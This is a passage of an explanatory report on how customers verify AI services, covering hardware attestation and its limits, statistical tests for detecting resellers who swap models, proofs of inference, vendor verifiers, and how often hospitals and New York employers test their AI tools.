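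The sample report expires after an hour, so a service in constant use would need at least 24 checks a day. A customer who wants to run them all has to write a program to do it, which amounts to building a small version of Cohere's proxy.

Customers who reach Phala through the intermediary OpenRouter normally connect to OpenRouter's servers, which then connect to Phala's. Only OpenRouter can verify the report on that second connection before sending the prompt. Most customers whose prompts went through OpenRouter to Phala before the November breach therefore could not have run the check on the live connection themselves.

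Chutes also provides evidence on request, and it warns people not to overstate what they have checked. Its *Private inference* distinguishes between evidence in the expected format and evidence whose signatures somebody has validated. A customer's script that downloads a report, finds all the expected fields and prints "OK" has checked only the format. Chutes also tells customers not to rely on "TEE" in a model's name.

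| Design | Who runs the verifier | Who supplies the reference values | If the customer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's PCC | The user's device | Apple | The check runs |
| Cohere on AMD | The customer's proxy, with Nvidia for the GPU | Cohere and Nvidia | The check runs on traffic through the proxy |
| Cohere on Intel | Intel, whose token the proxy verifies | Cohere, through a policy registered with Intel | The check runs on traffic through the proxy |
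| Tinfoil | The client library or web page | Tinfoil | The check runs for users of that client |
| Phala and Chutes | The customer's own program | The customer chooses a release to trust | No check |

Cloud companies that rent out TEEs don't fit this comparison well, because many of them verify their own reports. Gematik, which certifies digital health services in Germany, requires TEEs for electronic patient records so that the infrastructure provider has no technical way to access the keys. Yet Eisoldt and colleagues found that every major cloud provider they studied kept control of critical parts of the trusted software.

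### Missing usage figures

None of these providers' documents gives a check rate. Apple's posts don't give the number of requests that devices have refused to send, and Cohere's documentation doesn't give the share of customers who use the proxy. The missing rate matters less for Apple because the device checks every request, but a count of refusals would still show how often the check fails by accident.

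Phala and Chutes don't publish the most important figure, which is how many of their active customers requested a report in the past month. They could easily count these customers, because both companies require an API key with each request. As with downloads of signature files, the count would give only an upper limit on the share of customers who check the reports. Phala's *Private Inference* already displays the number of tokens the company handles each day.

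### Why reference values are missing

An AI provider can publish hashes of the software it writes. Other companies write the layers beneath that software, such as the firmware that starts the machine and the code on small helper chips. Customers often have no reference values for these layers.

The same problem affects a technology older than TEEs, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in most business computers that records which software loads at startup. TPMs have been standard for about twenty years, but Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* reports that nobody has built a public database of their known-good measurements.

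One reason is arithmetic. A TPM combines many measurements into a few registers, using this rule:

new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

Changing any component changes the final value. A company with three firmware versions, two boot loaders, four operating-system kernels and three sets of startup files could have 72 valid combinations (3 × 2 × 4 × 3) on one server model and 360 across five. The loading order also affects the value, and two identical machines can load the same parts in a different order.

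The other reasons involve the manufacturers. Some of them record data in undocumented formats, and Intel discloses some of its measurement methods only under confidentiality agreements. Most manufacturers don't publish reference values, although standards for doing so exist.

Large operators avoid having to approve every combination by checking the TPM's event log, which lists every item measured. The verifier recalculates the hashes from the log, confirms that they produce the signed value, and then judges each item separately. In the example, the company would have to approve 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 12 components instead of 72 combinations. But someone still has to know which 12 are good. Most organizations record the values from a machine they believe is clean, and if an attacker has already compromised that machine, the attacker's software becomes the reference.

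A customer's reference value can also be correct but cover too little of the software. According to Eisoldt and colleagues, the basic startup measurement on AMD's TEEs typically covers only the virtual firmware, leaving out the operating system and its files. Engineers have developed a way to include hashes of the operating system's kernel and startup files, but the host has to support it. Without this or a similar addition, the clinic's verifier could find a match on a machine running a different operating system.

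Even reading the report takes specialized code, because each hardware platform has its own format and cloud companies add their own wrappers (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026, *TrustMee*). One widely used open-source verifier treats Intel and AMD on ordinary servers and on Microsoft's Azure cloud as four separate platforms. A bug in the code for one platform can compromise the verification of all of them.

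Sadri Sinaki and colleagues propose that each report identify the code needed to verify it, and that the verifier run this code in a sandbox. Verifiers would then not need to support every platform in advance. But a dishonest server could supply code that approves everything, so the customer would also need to check the code's hash against a reference value.

### Attestation dilution

*On Attestation Dilution* (Castes, 2026) proposes measuring a system's "attestation dilution", the number of hashes in its report that the customer cannot recompute from source code. If the number is zero, the customer can in principle read all the software that matters and confirm that it is the software running.

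Castes works through the example of Arm's TEE for cloud servers, called CCA. Its report contains 13 hashes. Four describe configuration, and Castes sets them aside. The other nine describe software:

| Part of the chip | Software hashes | Typically known to a cloud customer |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor | 4 | 1 |
| Security processor, which produces the report | 3 | 0 |
| Processor that manages power and resets | 2 | 0 |
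| Total | 9 | 1 |

The dilution is therefore 9 − 1 = 8.

Customers typically know only one piece, the Realm Management Monitor, which manages the protected virtual machines. But the runtime firmware, another program on the main processor, has higher privileges and full access to those machines' memory. So a customer could read all of the Monitor's source code, confirm that its hash matched, and still know nothing about the firmware, which can read all of their data.

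The dilution score depends on who is checking the report. A large cloud company that writes its own firmware may have a dilution of zero on its own servers, while its customers have a high one. Scores also can't be compared across chip brands, because some designs split their software into more pieces. A manufacturer could improve its score by leaving a hash out of the report, but this would make the report less useful. Customers can at least notice when an unfamiliar hash changes, but they can't notice a change in something the hardware never measured, such as WhatsApp's settings.

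Castes rejects a more lenient definition, under which a hash would count as known if the customer could identify and trust whoever wrote the software, because customers could end up asking the cloud provider to vouch for the hashes. This is a good reason for a strict target, but a report that meets only the lenient definition still has some value. If Nvidia signs the reference values for a GPU's firmware, the clinic has to trust Nvidia, which it had to do anyway, but it doesn't have to take the AI company's word for what the GPU is running.

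Reports can be diluted even when the check rate is high. Apple publishes the finished software for each PCC release and some of the source code, but Dittmar and colleagues report that researchers can't rebuild the software from that code. By Castes' definition, PCC's reports are therefore diluted for everyone outside Apple, even though Apple's devices check them on every request. Researchers can still study the finished software, but this is much slower than reading source code.

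Some of the dilution is avoidable. Castes suggests running Arm's runtime firmware with fewer privileges, under an open-source monitor, so that customers would no longer need to trust the firmware. That would reduce the score from eight to seven. Reducing it to zero would require changes across the whole chip and the cooperation of several manufacturers.

### The IDC survey

The best-known figures on how organizations cope with all this come from a white paper by the research firm IDC, which the Confidential Computing Consortium sponsored. Confidential computing is the industry's name for running software in TEEs, and the consortium is a group of hardware makers, cloud providers and software developers that promotes it. The white paper, *Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025), reports answers that IDC collected from 600 IT leaders in July 2025. The press release, *New Study Finds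 Confidential Computing Emerging as a Strategic Imperative* (Linux Foundation, 2025), gives the number as "more than 600".

| Stage of adoption | Share of organizations |
|---|---|
| In production | 18.3% |
| Piloting or testing | 56.7% |
| Planning to deploy within 24 months | 18.7% |
| No plans | 6.3% |

The survey also asked about the "key challenges or risks" of adopting confidential computing. "Validating attestation chains of trust" came first, at 84.5%. The next two were that the technology is niche and has little proof behind it (77.7%) and that skilled staff are lacking (74.7%).

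Respondents could choose several answers, and 84.5% included validation among their challenges. The survey didn't measure how many would have put it first. People sometimes misquote the result, as when Unmitigated Risk writes that 84% of IT leaders consider validation their top challenge.

The survey also doesn't show how many organizations verify reports, because an organization that verifies every connection with great effort and one that gave up and trusted its cloud provider could both have chosen validation as a challenge. Most of the answers came from organizations that were still testing or planning. About 110 of the 600 were using TEEs in production, and 93 of the 600 didn't choose validation as a challenge. So at least 17 of the 110 did choose it, but the other 93 may all have found it easy.

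The sample isn't typical of AI customers either. Every respondent worked at least weekly on systems for confidential or regulated data, and their organizations had between 500 and 10,000 employees. A small clinic would probably find validation harder than they do. The sponsor has an interest in high adoption figures but no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard its members' technology is to check, so the 84.5% figure for difficulty may be more trustworthy than the 18.3% figure for adoption.

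### Correct checks on broken hardware

All of this assumes that only genuine hardware can sign a report, which isn't always true. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, researchers extracted signing keys from Intel's and AMD's current TEEs in October 2025 and demonstrated forged reports. In March 2026, another researcher extracted a root key from an older Intel chip, and no update can fix this.

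Someone with a working key can sign a report that contains the client's nonce, a recent patch level, all the right hashes and a public key of their own. The clinic's verifier would pass it and the client would send the letter. Every step of a completed check would have taken place. For this reason, a high check rate doesn't guarantee that customers will catch a bad service:

P(customer stops) = check rate × P(evidence is visibly wrong, given a bad service)

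In an invented example, the client completes the check on 98% of connections. If the provider has installed the wrong software by mistake, the report will nearly always show it, and the client will stop about 98% of the time. If an operator is forging reports with an extracted key, the reports will almost never reveal the problem, so the client will almost never stop. Raising the check rate to 100% would make almost no difference in that case.

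The value of checking therefore depends on whom the customer is worried about. Checking works well against careless providers and against attackers who break in over the internet and change the software. It is weakest against a determined operator with physical access to the machines, whom TEEs are supposed to keep out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists the secrecy of the hardware's signing key among the things the service provider must guarantee. So customers who use a TEE to avoid trusting the provider still have to trust the provider to some extent.

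Bednar argues, probably correctly, that Intel would never help a small AI company forge reports, because discovery would destroy Intel's reputation. But an operator with an extracted key can forge them without Intel's help.

Manufacturers can respond to a flaw by withdrawing trust from the affected chips, or by releasing a fix and raising the minimum patch level. Clients benefit only once they apply the new rules, which can take a while. In 2022, Intel's system kept classifying vulnerable machines as trusted for months after researchers disclosed the flaws.

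A service can also make one stolen key less useful. Meta added its own controls over which processors WhatsApp will trust. For PCC on Google's servers, Apple keeps a permanent public-style ledger of the approved hardware. It also requires evidence that traces back to at least two independent manufacturers for the components that could leak user data, so an attacker with a stolen key from only one of them would fail the check.

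## Whether buyers test the AI model itself

A hardware report can identify the program on a server, but it often leaves out the model's weights. When it does, a buyer who wants to know whether the model that answers is the one the provider promised has to run an identity test. No report or signature can show whether a model works well in a particular hospital. To find that out, the buyer has to run a performance test, which measures how well the model does the buyer's own work.

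### Testing identity from the answers

A language model picks each token at random, using probabilities it has calculated, so the same prompt usually gets a different answer each time. This means a customer can't check a model by comparing one answer with a reference answer, as they would compare two hashes. But they can compare many answers, because if a provider swaps in a smaller model, or compresses the right one to save money, some wordings become more common and others rarer.

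Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a statistical test. Suppose a company pays for access to an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. The test goes roughly like this:

1. The company chooses about 25 prompts, such as fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue.
2. It runs its own reference copy of the model and collects about ten answers to each prompt, each up to 50 tokens long.
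3. It sends the same prompts to the paid service, with the same settings, and collects the same number of answers.
4. It takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token.
5. It uses these counts to calculate a distance between the two sets of answers.
6. It flags the service if the distance is above a threshold.

The distance is:

distance = (average matches between two reference answers) + (average matches between two service answers) − 2 × (average matches between a reference answer and a service answer)

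If the service runs the right model, all three averages should be about the same and the distance should be close to zero. In an invented example, two reference answers match in 12 of the 50 positions on average, two answers from the service match in 14, and a reference answer matches a service answer in 11. The distance is then 12 + 14 − (2 × 11) = 4.

A distance of 4 might still be due to chance. To check, the company draws two sets of answers from its own reference copy, calculates the distance between them, and repeats this 1,000 times. If 50 of the 1,000 distances are above 1.5, a threshold of 1.5 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. The service's distance of 4 is well above that threshold, so the company flags the service.

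A company that ran this test every day at a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag an honest provider about 18 times a year. A 1% rate would reduce that to three or four times, but the company would miss more real changes.

In simulations with compressed and watermarked models, Gao and colleagues found a median power (the share of real changes a test catches) of 77.4%. The test nearly always detected a swap to a completely different model, except within Meta's Llama family, where it caught some swaps only about 75% of the time. It was much worse at detecting mild compression, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which many people would consider harmless.

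The answers for one audit cost less than $1, even at the most expensive service that Gao and colleagues tried. This doesn't include the cost of running the reference copy, and the largest open models, which customers are most likely to rent, need more hardware than most customers have.

Customers have no copy of a closed model to test against. Someone who buys GPT-5 through a reseller can compare the reseller's answers with those from OpenAI's own service. Someone who buys directly from OpenAI can only compare today's answers with last month's, which would reveal a change but not a substitution made from the start.

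### How a provider could pass the test dishonestly

A provider could use the cheaper model for only some requests. The distance above is a squared quantity, so it shrinks quickly as the swaps become rarer:

distance when a share s of answers is swapped = s² × distance when all answers are swapped

If the provider swaps only 10% of answers, the distance falls to 1% of what it would be if every answer were swapped. The customer would then need roughly 25,000 answers to notice, instead of 250. Collecting them would still cost less than $100 at the prices Gao and colleagues paid, but few customers would think of doing it.

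A provider could also learn to recognize the test prompts and send them to the right model. Wikipedia fragments in five languages don't look much like a law firm's usual traffic. Customers can make the test harder to recognize by using prompts from their own work.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports less encouraging results than the original simulations. This test's power to detect 8-bit compression in smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. It barely worked, since a test with a 5% false-alarm rate flags honest services just as often. The paper also reports large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, because companies use different software to serve it. A flag therefore shows that the service differs from the reference copy, but the reason may be innocent.

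### Substitution in paid services

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 endpoints that nine companies offered for four Llama models, and flagged 11. They were fairly lenient, since they accepted a service if it matched either the full-precision model or the common 16-bit version. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimization that would change the answers. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as a different company's model would have been. (Liang co-founded one of the nine companies, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this.)

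These models are now old and the services have changed, so the 11 out of 31 says little about the rate today.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", resellers that offer access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the answers come from. Their customers are often in countries that the developers don't serve. Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models at each of three popular resellers.

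Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a service a set of carefully chosen questions and finds the model in its database with the most similar answers. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (46%) matched the wrong model. Another three matched the right one, but their answers were unusually different from that model's.

Zhang and colleagues measured the error rates of both tests on six endpoints they built themselves, three running the advertised model and three running a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. For Gao and colleagues' test, the rates were 4.7% and 18.7%. If 100 out of 1,000 services were cheating, Gao and colleagues' test would catch about 81 of them but also flag about 42 of the 900 honest ones. A customer should therefore be careful about accusing a provider, since about a third of the flagged services would be innocent.

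Error rates of 3% to 5% can't explain 11 failures out of 24, so some of the resellers' endpoints almost certainly differed from what customers were paying for. It is less clear which models they were serving. At two resellers, "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics contest. A model that small should have done far worse. LLMmap can only choose from the models in its database, so the real model may have been one that the database doesn't include. In another case, "Gemini-2.0-flash" matched Gemini-2.5-flash, which is newer.

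Informal testing could easily miss a swap. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On a set of difficult science questions, the real Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% and GPT-4o-mini 44.6%, so a customer who tried those questions would not have noticed the swap. The gap was wider on the mathematics contest, where they scored 3.3% and 14.4%. The reseller charged 9% more than OpenAI. Across the 24 endpoints, higher prices didn't seem to bring better service, although the sample is too small to rule out a link.

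These resellers are not typical of paid AI services. Zhang and colleagues excluded official cloud partners and intermediaries that disclose their routing, such as OpenRouter, and they don't claim that their results apply even to the other 14 shadow APIs they identified.

Zhang and colleagues found the 17 shadow APIs in the code of 187 academic papers, including 116 accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. These customers publish research on language models, so they are better able than almost anyone to run an identity test, and using the wrong model could invalidate their results. The study doesn't report how many of them tested the service first. There seems to be no public figure for how often any group of customers runs such a test.

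Some companies have started to sell such tests, and several resellers now display "model verification passed" badges. A badge would mean little a week later, because a reseller can switch models at any time. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat a short test every day or every few thousand requests.

### Checking individual answers

The tests above need hundreds of answers because they treat the service as a black box. A provider that cooperates can make checking much more efficient.

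One way to test the model is for the provider and the checker to agree on a random seed, the number that determines a computer's "random" choices. The checker can then rerun the prompt with that seed on a reference copy of the model, and should get nearly the same tokens if the provider is running the same model. *DiFR* (2025) develops this method and a variant in which the checker compares compressed records of the model's intermediate calculations.

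Suppose the provider swaps 10% of its answers, and rerunning an answer reliably reveals a swap. A checker who reruns 50 answers chosen at random has a 99.5% chance of catching at least one swap (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). The black-box test would need about 25,000 answers.

The tokens don't quite match because servers process many customers' requests in batches. The make-up of a batch slightly affects rounding, which occasionally changes a token. Turning batching off would solve the problem but make the service much slower. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a faster solution, in which the server rechecks tokens only for requests that need exactly repeatable answers. When one request in 11 needed this, the server stayed within 3% of its normal speed. But if customers asked for repeatable answers only when they planned to check them, a dishonest provider would know which requests to serve honestly. *DiFR* avoids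 this problem by tolerating small mismatches.

For a closed model, the customer can't rerun anything. The provider would need to prove that it ran the right model without revealing the weights, which is what a zero-knowledge proof does:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights. This is a short value, similar to a hash, that fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. For each answer, the provider generates a proof that these weights and this prompt produce it.
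3. The customer's software verifies the proof against the commitment, which takes far less work than running the model.

The second step used to be hopelessly slow. Gao and colleagues cite a system from 2022 that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. *Sable* (2026), published in November, compares more recent systems. The table gives the time needed to prove 1,000 tokens for each billion parameters in the model:

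| System | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 30.2 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | 0.56 seconds | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 0.48 to 0.75 seconds | No |

Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, but part of the speedup comes from a better graphics processor. FlashProve's figure is for a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the figure counts only the parameters used.

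At Sable's speed, proving 1,000 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters takes about 15 to 24 seconds. A modern graphics processor running a model that size can average very roughly a quarter of a millisecond per token when it processes many at once, so the proof takes perhaps 60 to 100 times as long as the computation it proves. Few customers would pay for that on every answer. But if a provider had to prove only a random 1% of answers, chosen after it had sent them, its computing costs would roughly double at most.

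Proving time varies widely between tools. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that, on ordinary processors, proving 16 tokens took 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and 526 seconds for a larger version.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster check with a weaker guarantee. The provider commits to a record of every intermediate value in the calculation, then reveals the values along a path through the network. Because this is a spot check, it can miss cheating elsewhere in the network. For a model with 7 billion parameters, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove the entire calculation. The customer's software downloaded 3.4 megabytes and verified the result in about 12 milliseconds.

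| Method | What the provider must do | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Compare many answers | Nothing | A reference copy or a trusted service |
| Rerun with the same seed | Use an agreed seed | A reference copy |
| Spot-check a committed record | Keep the record and reveal parts of it | A verifier and the right commitment |
| Verify a full proof | Generate the proof | A verifier and the right commitment |

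The commitment is a reference value, so it has the same problem as the hashes in a hardware report. A proof shows that the provider used the weights it committed to, but not that those weights are the advertised model. Anyone can calculate the correct commitment for an open-weight model. If the model is closed, a commitment could still show that customers are getting the same model an outside evaluator tested, provided the evaluator also verified proofs against that commitment.

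### Moonshot's vendor verifier

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, releases the weights of its Kimi models, and many other companies sell access to them. Moonshot also has its own paid service. In 2025 it began testing the other companies' versions and publishing the results.

Moonshot explains in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that users kept reporting strange benchmark scores after it released its K2 Thinking model. Many of these users had chosen the wrong settings, so Moonshot made its own service enforce the right ones. But it also found a stark difference between its service and another company's on one benchmark, and after testing more companies' services, it concluded that such differences were widespread.

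The original verifier focused on tool calls, which AI agents use to run other programs. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the verifier sends a vendor the same prompts that Moonshot used on its own service, then compares when the model makes a tool call and whether the call has the right format. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists results for 15 November 2025, in which the official service made 1,958 tool calls and the version sold by Fireworks, an American company, made 1,703, or 13% fewer. All the calls from both services were valid, so a customer who checked only the format would have missed the difference.

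With a later model, Kimi K2.6, Moonshot released a broader version with six parts. The first checks whether the vendor enforces the right settings. The others test reading text in images, answering questions about images, long mathematical reasoning, tool calls, and programming. Long answers reveal faults, such as excessive compression, that short ones hide. Customers can run everything except the programming test, which depends on software that Moonshot hasn't released.

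The full set took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, or 240 processor-hours. That is trivial for a model developer but a lot for a customer choosing between ten vendors, especially one that wants to repeat the test every month.

Moonshot has several advantages over a customer. It has the reference copy, it knows which faults are common, and bad versions of its model damage its reputation. It can also get faults fixed, because it works with the developers of the main programs for serving models and lets vendors test new models before release. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes using the verifier to debug Kimi K2 on vLLM, one of those programs. The fix included updates to the templates that control how the program lays out a conversation for the model, which helped everyone who used the new templates, whether or not they had heard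 of the verifier.

However, Moonshot competes with the vendors it grades, so it has a reason to make its own service look best. Publishing most of the tests limits this problem because vendors can repeat them and dispute the results. But a vendor could also cheat by recognizing the published prompts and giving them special treatment. The verifier is therefore better suited to catching mistakes than fraud, and most of what Moonshot found seems to have been mistakes.

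Moonshot doesn't report how many customers have run the verifier themselves or changed vendors because of the results.

### Why the right model can still perform badly

Zhang and colleagues found that a service can pass an identity test and still perform badly. The test, LLMmap, matched "Gemini-2.5-flash" to the correct model at all three resellers. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, the official service scored 83.8% and the resellers about 37%. The researchers suspect that the resellers had turned off or sharply limited the model's reasoning to save money, which would leave its style of answering intact.

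A customer could have found this in an hour by trying a few hundred exam questions. But exam questions don't measure how well a model will work on a hospital's own patients. Those patients may be older or sicker than the people in the developer's data, or their doctors may write notes differently, so the hospital has to test the model on its own records.

Suppose a hospital buys a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the vendor says it catches 75% of cases. The hospital runs the model on last year's 10,000 patients, 400 of whom developed sepsis. The model flags 1,000 patients, including 240 of the 400, so it catches 60% of cases and 24% of its alerts are right. To test for bias, the hospital calculates the same figures separately for men and women, or for different ethnic groups.

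With 400 cases, the 95% interval around the 60% runs from about 55% to 65%, so the hospital can be fairly confident that the vendor's figure doesn't hold there. A small rural hospital with 20 cases, of which the model caught 12, would also get 60%, but its interval would run from roughly 40% to 80%, so it couldn't tell whether the vendor was right. Splitting the 20 cases by ethnic group would be nearly useless. Unless they pooled their data, small hospitals would struggle to test models even with enough money and skilled staff.

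The surveys below cover this kind of testing, which is different from reviewing individual answers. A doctor who reads an AI-written note before signing it may catch an error in that note, but the hospital doesn't learn how often the tool makes errors unless somebody counts the corrections.

### Hospitals

The best-known figures come from a 2025 study in *Health Affairs* by Nong and colleagues, which used a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 US hospitals. Of these hospitals, 65% used AI or other predictive models. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 61% of those users had evaluated their models for accuracy on their own organization's data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

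Testing was more common at hospitals that developed their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger health system. So the hospitals that tested less were often poorer, independent hospitals that bought a finished model, usually from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Nong and colleagues think the main reason is that building and testing a model take similar skills. Hospitals also tested models for billing or outpatient follow-up less often than models that predict risks for inpatients.

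The headline figures probably understate how many hospitals do some testing. The survey, which the American Hospital Association runs every year, asks what proportion of a hospital's predictive models it has evaluated. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, another study that uses the survey, counts a hospital as testing only if it evaluated most or all of them. The 61% and 44% look like figures of this kind, because they are close to the "most or all" rows for 2023:

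| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested most or all models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested most or all models for bias | 44% | 57% |

In 2024, most hospitals that used predictive AI said they tested most of it, and the share was rising. These rates are far higher than Docker's 0.05% or any other rate for an optional check in software security. Hospitals have a lot at stake, and they may need to test a model only once or a few times a year, while a Docker customer downloads images constantly.

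There are reasons to discount the figures. Hospitals reported on themselves, usually through one senior IT person, and only about half of those invited in 2024 replied. A hospital could answer "evaluated" after a study of 10,000 patients or after a quick look at a vendor's dashboard. In 2024, 15% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had tested for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether it had tested for bias. The survey also doesn't show what hospitals did after a bad result. A hospital that found its sepsis model caught 60% of cases instead of 75%, and kept using it unchanged, would count as having tested it. Keeping it might be sensible if the alternative was no model.

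Hospitals have since moved quickly to generative AI, the kind that writes text. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was writing notes from recordings of appointments, at 73%. The study measured which tools hospitals used and who made them, but not whether the hospitals tested them. The earlier survey questions on local testing covered only predictive AI, so there seems to be no national figure for local testing of generative tools.

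Hospitals probably test generative AI less often than predictive AI. Hospitals that build their own models test more, and among hospitals that used generative AI, only 29% had developed some of it themselves, compared with 55% for predictive AI. Generative tools are also harder to test. A hospital can check a sepsis prediction against whether the patient developed sepsis, but someone has to read an AI-generated note to decide whether it left out anything important.

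### Employers in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. The employer must post a summary of the results online and notify applicants that it uses the tool. The employer, who is usually the tool vendor's customer, must arrange this check but delegates the testing to the auditor.

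The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum and only requires employers to publish the ratio.

In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that the students and researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

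This doesn't mean that 95% of employers broke the law, because some don't use such tools. Others use them but have decided that the law doesn't apply. It covers only tools that replace human judgment or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Nobody outside a company can tell whether its decision is right, so the compliance rate is unknown.

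The 5% also isn't a testing rate, because it leaves out unpublished audits. Auditors told researchers in a related study that some clients had paid for an audit and then chosen not to publish it. An employer with a bad result has a strong reason to withhold it, because applicants could use the published numbers in a lawsuit, while the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation. This could explain why only nine of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level.

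Even a published audit may contain little information about the employer's own applicants. The city lets employers pool their data with other companies that use the same tool, and several of the 18 employers had posted the same report as another employer or the vendor. The audits also measure only bias by race and sex, so an employer could comply fully without finding out whether the tool picks good employees.

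The city didn't check the audits very carefully either. The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city enforced the law up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Enforcement relied on complaints, but 75% of the staff's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the right agency. The agency has agreed to make most of the comptroller's recommended changes.

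The hospital and employer figures can't be compared directly, because hospitals had little to lose by answering a survey, whereas employers had to publish results that could be used against them. If hospitals had to post the accuracy of every model on their websites, the share with published results would probably be much lower than 71%. More than 5% of employers might say that they test their tools if they could answer in confidence.

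### What the EU AI Act requires of deployers

The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems, from deployers, which use them in their work. Most duties for deployers concern "high-risk" systems, a category that includes tools for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days earlier through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July. VdA, a Portuguese law firm, gives the new dates:

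| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are part of a product or its safety components | 2 August 2028 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Section 3 contains the deployers' duties, most of them in Article 26. A deployer will have to:

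- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign trained people to oversee the system;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system and tell the provider about risks and serious incidents;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

Public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that use AI to judge creditworthiness, must also assess an AI system's effects on people's fundamental rights before they use it.

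None of these duties explicitly requires a deployer to measure the system's accuracy on its own data. The Act assigns testing mainly to the provider, who must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. A careful deployer might decide that it can't monitor a system properly without testing it locally, but another might appoint a supervisor, keep the logs and wait for complaints, and could argue that it had complied.

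Deployers currently have fewer duties. They must not use AI for practices the Act bans. Since 2 December 2026, these have included generating intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. Separate transparency rules cover deepfakes and some other AI-generated content. Until December 2027, an employer in the EU that uses AI to screen applicants has no duty under the Act to monitor how well the tool works, although discrimination and data protection laws already apply.

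## Why customers skip checks

Where no law requires a check, customers decide whether to run it. Many never consider it, because they haven't heard of it or nothing on the screen reminds them. Even for a well-informed customer, the burden of some checks would probably outweigh the benefit, and other checks are worth running only if nobody else does.

### Herley's argument

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are usually making a rational choice. The method was to compare two totals for the whole population: the effort of following a piece of advice for a year, and the harm from the attack it guards against. Advice is worth following only if:

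cost per user < (fall in a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim) × (harm to each victim)

Experts told people to inspect web addresses for signs of a phishing site, but this could take far more time than it saved. About 0.37% of users fell victim each year, and Herley assumed that each victim spent 10 hours sorting it out, which averages 2.22 minutes a year across all users. Inspecting addresses for just one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long. At twice the US minimum wage, the time spent by the country's 180 million online adults would have been worth $15.9 billion a year, and the time saved at most $96 million.

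Counting stolen money makes little difference. Herley estimated US phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per online adult, and banks repaid most of it. The estimate was lower than most, but even losses ten times as high would have come to $3.33 per adult, or about 28 minutes of work at the minimum wage.

Following one piece of advice also leaves people less time for the others. The US government's list of security tips for ordinary users had 51 entries, each leading to at least a page of text. A company that uses AI could be in a similar position if its suppliers expect it to verify packages, read component lists, examine hardware reports and test models.

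Platt (2011), in *Don't Get Me Started*, a column for programmers, agreed with Herley's argument and blamed the people who give instructions they should know users won't follow. Herley was more careful, writing that much of the advice is beneficial and that his paper should not encourage anyone to ignore it.

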